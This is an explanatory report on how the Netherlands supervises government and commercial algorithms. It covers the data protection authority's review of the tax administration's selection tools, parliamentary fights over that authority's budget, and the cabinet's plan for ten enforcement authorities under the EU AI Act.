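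Van Huffelen advised against the motion, telling the Tweede Kamer that the government was already going to do what Leijten asked. The AP had received money, the directorate would work with other supervisors, and the government would keep checking that the AP had enough capacity. She did not address the AP's powers, although six weeks earlier she had acknowledged that supervision beyond personal data had no legal basis. More staff would not change that. The motion could not have created such powers either, but it would have put pressure on the government to provide them.

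Van Huffelen was more open to a motion from Kathmann, Van Baarle and Bouchallikh, and left the decision on it to the House. They asked her to investigate whether teams of experts with full, confidential access to an algorithm could help to combat discrimination. Kathmann got the idea from Joris Krijger, a doctoral researcher at Erasmus University, who had argued that a register alone was not enough.

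### The tax administration under supervision

The AP's supervision of the tax administration since then shows that its GDPR powers can be far-reaching but slow to work. In 2024 the AP placed the tax administration under a special supervision arrangement to achieve lasting improvements in data protection, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

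Much of this work concerns algorithms. The tax administration uses more than 100 automated tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. For example, returns in which somebody deducts home financing costs for the first time often contain mistakes, and a selection tool can find these returns before the tax administration sends out a wrong assessment.

In August 2025 the AP reported on these tools, based on the tax administration's own answers. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or the tax administration had not documented the reasons for them. It did not seem to check regularly for discrimination. In some cases no human was involved, or the tax administration did not know whether one was. The AP concluded that the tax administration could not show that it had examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination everywhere, but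 not that the tools discriminated. It told the tax administration to test the tools against the law.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens planned to follow closely how the tax administration tested all of these tools against the GDPR in 2026 and changed them where necessary. It also promised guidance on using data about people's origin. An organisation may need this data to find out whether a tool disadvantages people of a certain origin, but the GDPR protects it especially strictly.

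In November 2026, the AP assessed data protection at the tax administration in *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), which covers 2024 to mid-2026. The tax administration failed ten of the twelve points the AP checked, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It did not have enough systems to record who looks at which data, and some systems gave too many employees access. It could not show that people intervened meaningfully in decisions where algorithms played a part, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria.

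The failures on access are the kind Leijten had said the AP could not check. The results also come from inside the organisation that had caused the benefits scandal, so the AP was clearly doing more than consulting. But it used powers it already had under the GDPR, and it examined a single large organisation over more than two years. Nobody could repeat that effort for every public body that uses algorithms.

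After complaints, the AP investigated why the tax administration put citizens' personal identification numbers in payment references, where others could see them. The AP found that this was unnecessary and broke the law, and asked the tax administration to stop. The tax administration admitted the violation in 2025 and planned to remove the numbers from new payment references by the end of 2026.

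The AP faces a harder choice with the selection tools. It could ban those that the tax administration cannot justify, but the tax administration relies on them to process huge numbers of returns, and a sudden ban could lead to more wrong assessments. In November 2026 the AP urged extra investment and said that data protection needed higher priority. The tax administration said it expected to need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere, but was looking for improvements it could make sooner.

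## Money, and the new division of tasks under the AI Act

The government announced a cut to the AP's budget two months before the AP called for extra investment at the tax administration. It was also preparing a law that would make the AP the main Dutch supervisor under the AI Act.

### What the directorate and the AP receive

In December 2023 Van Huffelen told the House that the algorithm directorate would get 1 million euros in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. Actual spending may have differed from these planned amounts.

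The small budget limited what the directorate could take on. In May 2023, 36 experts from universities, supervisors, companies and civil society discussed its plans for the next year. They advised it to keep to its three goals, partly because these were already ambitious for 2 million euros. The directorate did not open its own desk for complaints about algorithms, because experts had warned that people would get lost among too many desks. Instead, it would list the existing desks and check whether people could find them.

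In 2024 the ministry of economic affairs gave the directorate and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, a shared 3.1 million euros to prepare for the AI Act, according to the Tweede Kamer (2024). The total was more than the directorate's regular budget for the year.

The AP as a whole has a much larger budget, but it is shrinking. The AP will have 56.8 million euros in 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The cut is 3.8 million smaller than the one in the previous year's plans, but larger cuts follow from 2028. By 2030 the AP would have 49.4 million, about 18 per cent less than in 2026. The AP says it needs 100 million.

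These figures come from the budget that the cabinet of D66 leader Rob Jetten presented in September 2026, which parliament can still amend. Sandra Molenaar, the director of the consumer association Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible at a time when data leaks are growing and AI is on the rise.

The directorate's planned 3.6 million is about 6 per cent of the AP's 2026 budget. If the AP spares the directorate from cuts, it has to spend less on its other work, including the investigations that can lead to a fine or a ban. Monterie reported that the AP already had great difficulty handling privacy complaints on time.

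### The dispute over the AP's budget

The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services had recommended giving the AP a much larger budget so that it could carry out its legal tasks. In January 2025 SP leader Jimmy Dijk, in *Motie van het lid Dijk c.s.* (Dijk, 2025), asked the government for a fuller response to this recommendation and an estimate of the necessary investment before the summer. In May his party colleague Michiel van Nispen went further, asking the government in *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (Van Nispen, 2025) to take at least a first step towards a larger budget in 2026.

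The VVD thought the AP should first make better use of the money it had. In a committee debate on 18 March 2025, its member Dral said that the AP's budget had grown "exponentially" for years, but that the AP regularly held untenable views on the law. Her main example was the Dutch tennis association, which the AP had fined more than half a million euros over its use of members' data. The case had dragged on since 2019 and gone to the EU's Court of Justice. Dral said such strictness made other organisations afraid to share data even when they were allowed to. She preferred the British supervisor's approach, which in her view told people how they could do something, not only what was forbidden.

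According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Van Nispen called the claim of exponential growth utter nonsense. He said the budget had risen a little, but the AP had also received many new tasks. He thought it was too easy to underfund a supervisor and then tell it to set better priorities. Dral answered that the AP was not badly off compared with its counterparts in other European countries. Van Nispen said it was very small compared with other Dutch supervisors.

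Both comparisons can be right, but neither shows how much money the AP needs for its tasks. Dral's examples do not show this either. More staff would not have changed the AP's reading of the law in the tennis case. Her other example was a website with deepfake pornography of well-known Dutch women. Offlimits, an organisation that combats online abuse, had asked the AP to act in October 2024, and the site went offline only on the day of the debate. Dral attributed the delay to wrong priorities, but it could equally have been due to too little capacity, as Van Nispen argued.

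### The evaluation of the AP

The committee had just received an evaluation of the AP, commissioned by the AP itself and supervised by an independent committee. The PVV member Valize thought this looked bad, since whoever pays for a study can influence it. Van Nispen replied that having the government commission it would be no better, because the AP also investigates the government, and that the conclusions were sharp anyway.

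According to Dral, the evaluation contained ten good recommendations. One was that the AP's advisory council should act more like a supervisory board. Dral also wanted ministers to be able to choose members of that council, instead of only appointing the AP's nominees. That could bring in other views, but it would give the government more influence over a body that has to supervise it.

Barbara Kathmann, now of GroenLinks-PvdA, wanted the AP to explain its sanctions in public. She also wanted to move it from the justice ministry to the interior ministry, because the AP sometimes has to investigate the justice ministry. That would not solve the problem, since the interior ministry is responsible for algorithms too. The AP announced an improvement plan. Kathmann welcomed the plan but added that parliament also had to write clearer laws.

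The House voted on 20 May 2025, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bescherming persoonsgegevens en digitale grondrechten* (2025) shows:

- It rejected Van Nispen's motion for a larger budget. The SP, GroenLinks-PvdA, the Party for the Animals, DENK, Volt, the ChristenUnie and JA21 voted for it.
- It rejected Dral's motion on the advisory council, which D66 supported along with the VVD, the CDA and three smaller parties.
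- It adopted another motion by Van Nispen, on publishing algorithms that may use risk profiling in the algorithm register. D66 voted for it and the VVD against.

D66 therefore voted against the larger budget, a year and a half after Dekker-Abdulaziz left the House. Its nine votes would not have changed the outcome.

The discussion continued in June 2026, when the D66 member El Boujdaini said that the AP had received more than 44,000 reports of data leaks in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before. She asked the government to find out what the AP needed to prevent problems instead of reacting to them. The CDA member Zwinkels asked which risks the AP would not address if it lacked capacity.

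According to the Tweede Kamer, state secretary for justice Van Bruggen replied that the AP was independent and made such choices itself, within its means. The AP was developing indicators with her ministry to show whether it used its money well, and had freed up staff for this. The indicators could help settle the dispute between the VVD and the SP. Van Bruggen could not yet say when they would be ready, but promised to ask.

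### What the supervisors advised

The AI Act distinguishes two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first covers products that EU law already regulates, such as machines and medical devices. The second covers about thirty uses in eight areas, including education, employment and public benefits. National bodies, which the act calls "market surveillance authorities", each enforce it for a particular group of systems.

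The government asked the supervisors how to divide this work. The AP and RDI held workshops with many of their colleagues. *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (AP and RDI, 2023) then proposed that the five existing product supervisors also check the AI in the products they oversee. For the other high-risk uses, it gave two options. The government could assign each use to the sectoral supervisor closest to it, or assign several uses to one broad supervisor that would draw on the knowledge of the others. The RDI would coordinate the work on products, and the AP would coordinate the work on the other high-risk uses. Neither would take over another supervisor's responsibility.

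The RDI repeated the case for sectoral supervisors in 2024. It argued in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* that they could weigh the risks best because they knew their fields. It also asked for a law that would require supervisors to cooperate and let them exchange the necessary information. Such a law would have filled the gap that Kathmann had pointed out in 2023.

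The supervisors stated in their final advice of 7 November 2024, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), that they could take on new tasks only with enough money and staff. This also applied to sectoral supervisors that would not become market surveillance authorities but would have to share their knowledge. Each ministry normally pays for its own supervisors, but the RDI suggested that a central fund might suit this work better because AI crosses the boundaries between ministries.

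### Ten authorities

The cabinet took almost a year and a half to decide. On 20 April 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, presented a plan for ten market surveillance authorities (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). She said the cabinet had largely followed the supervisors' advice.

| Part of the AI Act | Planned Dutch authority |
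|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP, except for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions, which go to the financial markets authority AFM |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | AP, with the AFM and the central bank DNB for financial institutions |
| High-risk uses in biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes | AP |
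| Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB, with the AP for non-financial services |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT |
| Courts | The procurator general at the Supreme Court and the president of the Council of State's administrative law division, each for their own courts |
| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | RDI, ILT and the inspectorates for consumer goods, labour and health |

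The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

The RDI becomes the central contact point for questions about the act. Together with the AP, it has to make sure that all ten authorities interpret the act the same way.

The plan combines both options from 2023. Banks, insurers and manufacturers keep their existing supervisors. The AP gets most of the areas without an obvious supervisor, because the cabinet did not want several sectoral bodies to each extend their powers and build up new expertise. Of the eight high-risk areas, the AP would cover five completely and two in part.

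In finance, sectoral supervisors would stay in charge, as Dekker-Abdulaziz had wanted. The AFM and DNB, for example, would supervise an insurer that uses AI to price health cover. But the AP's new powers would reach well beyond central government. It could check a company that uses AI to select job applicants or a municipality that uses AI to assess benefit claims.

For most of the high-risk uses that would go to the AP, providers assess their own systems before putting them on the market and need no outside approval. The exception is some cases of biometrics. The AP would therefore often be the first outsider to check a provider's assessment, which makes its capacity especially important.

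### A separate branch within the AP

The cabinet wants AI supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it. One AP board member would be responsible for AI supervision and represent it externally. The AP could not take a decision under the AI Act without that member's consent, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat.

The two laws can conflict, for instance over the data about people's origin that an organisation may need to test an AI system for discrimination. With a separate board member, the AP's privacy staff could not decide the AI question alone. But Aerdts did not explain what would happen if the two branches reached opposite conclusions about the same system. The CDA later asked how the arrangement would work in practice.

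The authorities also have to set up a joint "sandbox", where companies can ask for legal and technical advice while they develop an AI system. The AI Act required one from August 2026, and in May 2025 the House asked the government to give it priority. The VVD asked whether the government could declare the whole country a sandbox. That would not free companies from the rules, because the authorities cannot suspend the rules even inside the sandbox.

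### Questions about fragmentation and cost

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains written questions from five parties about the plan. The VVD found that Aerdts had explained how the cabinet would spread supervision, but not why. The CDA asked how people and companies would know where to go. The contact point at the RDI partly solves this, since it can direct questions to the right authority.

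Disagreements between authorities are harder to resolve. D66 asked what instruments the AP and RDI would have for promoting a uniform approach, and suggested joint guidelines. JA21, a conservative party, asked whether the AP and RDI could enforce coordination, and which authority would take the lead when several were responsible for the same system. The April plan gave the AP and RDI the task of coordinating, but Aerdts mentioned no power to overrule another authority.

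The supervisors had been asking for extra money since 2023, but by April 2026 they were still working out the costs. Aerdts left open whether they would receive extra funds or have to move money from other work. Kathmann's party, now called PRO, thought it unrealistic to expect that the new tasks would not raise costs. D66 asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision must not suffer.

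That question became more pressing in September, when the cabinet announced the AP's budget for the following years. If the AP has to pay for its AI Act work out of a falling budget, it will have fewer people to enforce the GDPR, which remains its strongest tool against algorithms that the AI Act does not cover.

### Rules without a Dutch enforcer

Member states had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer (2024), but the Netherlands missed that date. Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had accepted the delay in order to design the supervision carefully. PRO saw a pattern of late digital legislation, and the VVD asked whether the European Commission could start infringement proceedings.

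The authorities need a Dutch implementing act before they can use their powers under the AI Act. The government opened a six-week public consultation on the draft in April 2026, while the future supervisors tested whether they could work with it. In its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AFM identified flaws that could hinder its work, such as a lack of rules for publishing decisions and problems with sharing confidential information.

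The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat planned to put a revised bill before the cabinet around the summer and then ask the Council of State for advice. The bill can go to the House after that, but only once the cabinet has found all the money for it, so the unresolved costs can also delay the law. Both houses of parliament then have to approve it.

The AI Act itself applies directly in every member state, whether or not the Dutch bill is ready:

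- The bans on certain practices, such as manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images, have applied since February 2025.
- New transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission also began to enforce the act, according to Monterie (2026), in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*.
- From December 2027 certain organisations must carry out a test before they use a high-risk AI system. The AP advised them in August 2026 to start preparing, according to Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*.

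In April 2026 Aerdts expected the EU to postpone some of the act's dates, because it was negotiating changes to reduce the burden on companies. A later start for the high-risk rules gives the Netherlands more time to pass its bill, but the bans and the transparency duties already apply.

Until the bill becomes law, Dutch supervisors have to use their existing powers. The AP can enforce the GDPR. The consumer authority ACM can intervene when an algorithm misleads consumers, the AFM when a financial institution manipulates its customers, and the RDI when an algorithm threatens the security of telecoms networks.

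These powers cover some of what the AI Act forbids. A company that scrapes photographs of faces from the internet processes personal data, so the AP can investigate it under the GDPR. But manipulative AI does not always need personal data, as the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat acknowledged. If consumer and financial law do not cover such a system either, its use can be illegal under the AI Act even though no Dutch supervisor has the power to stop it.
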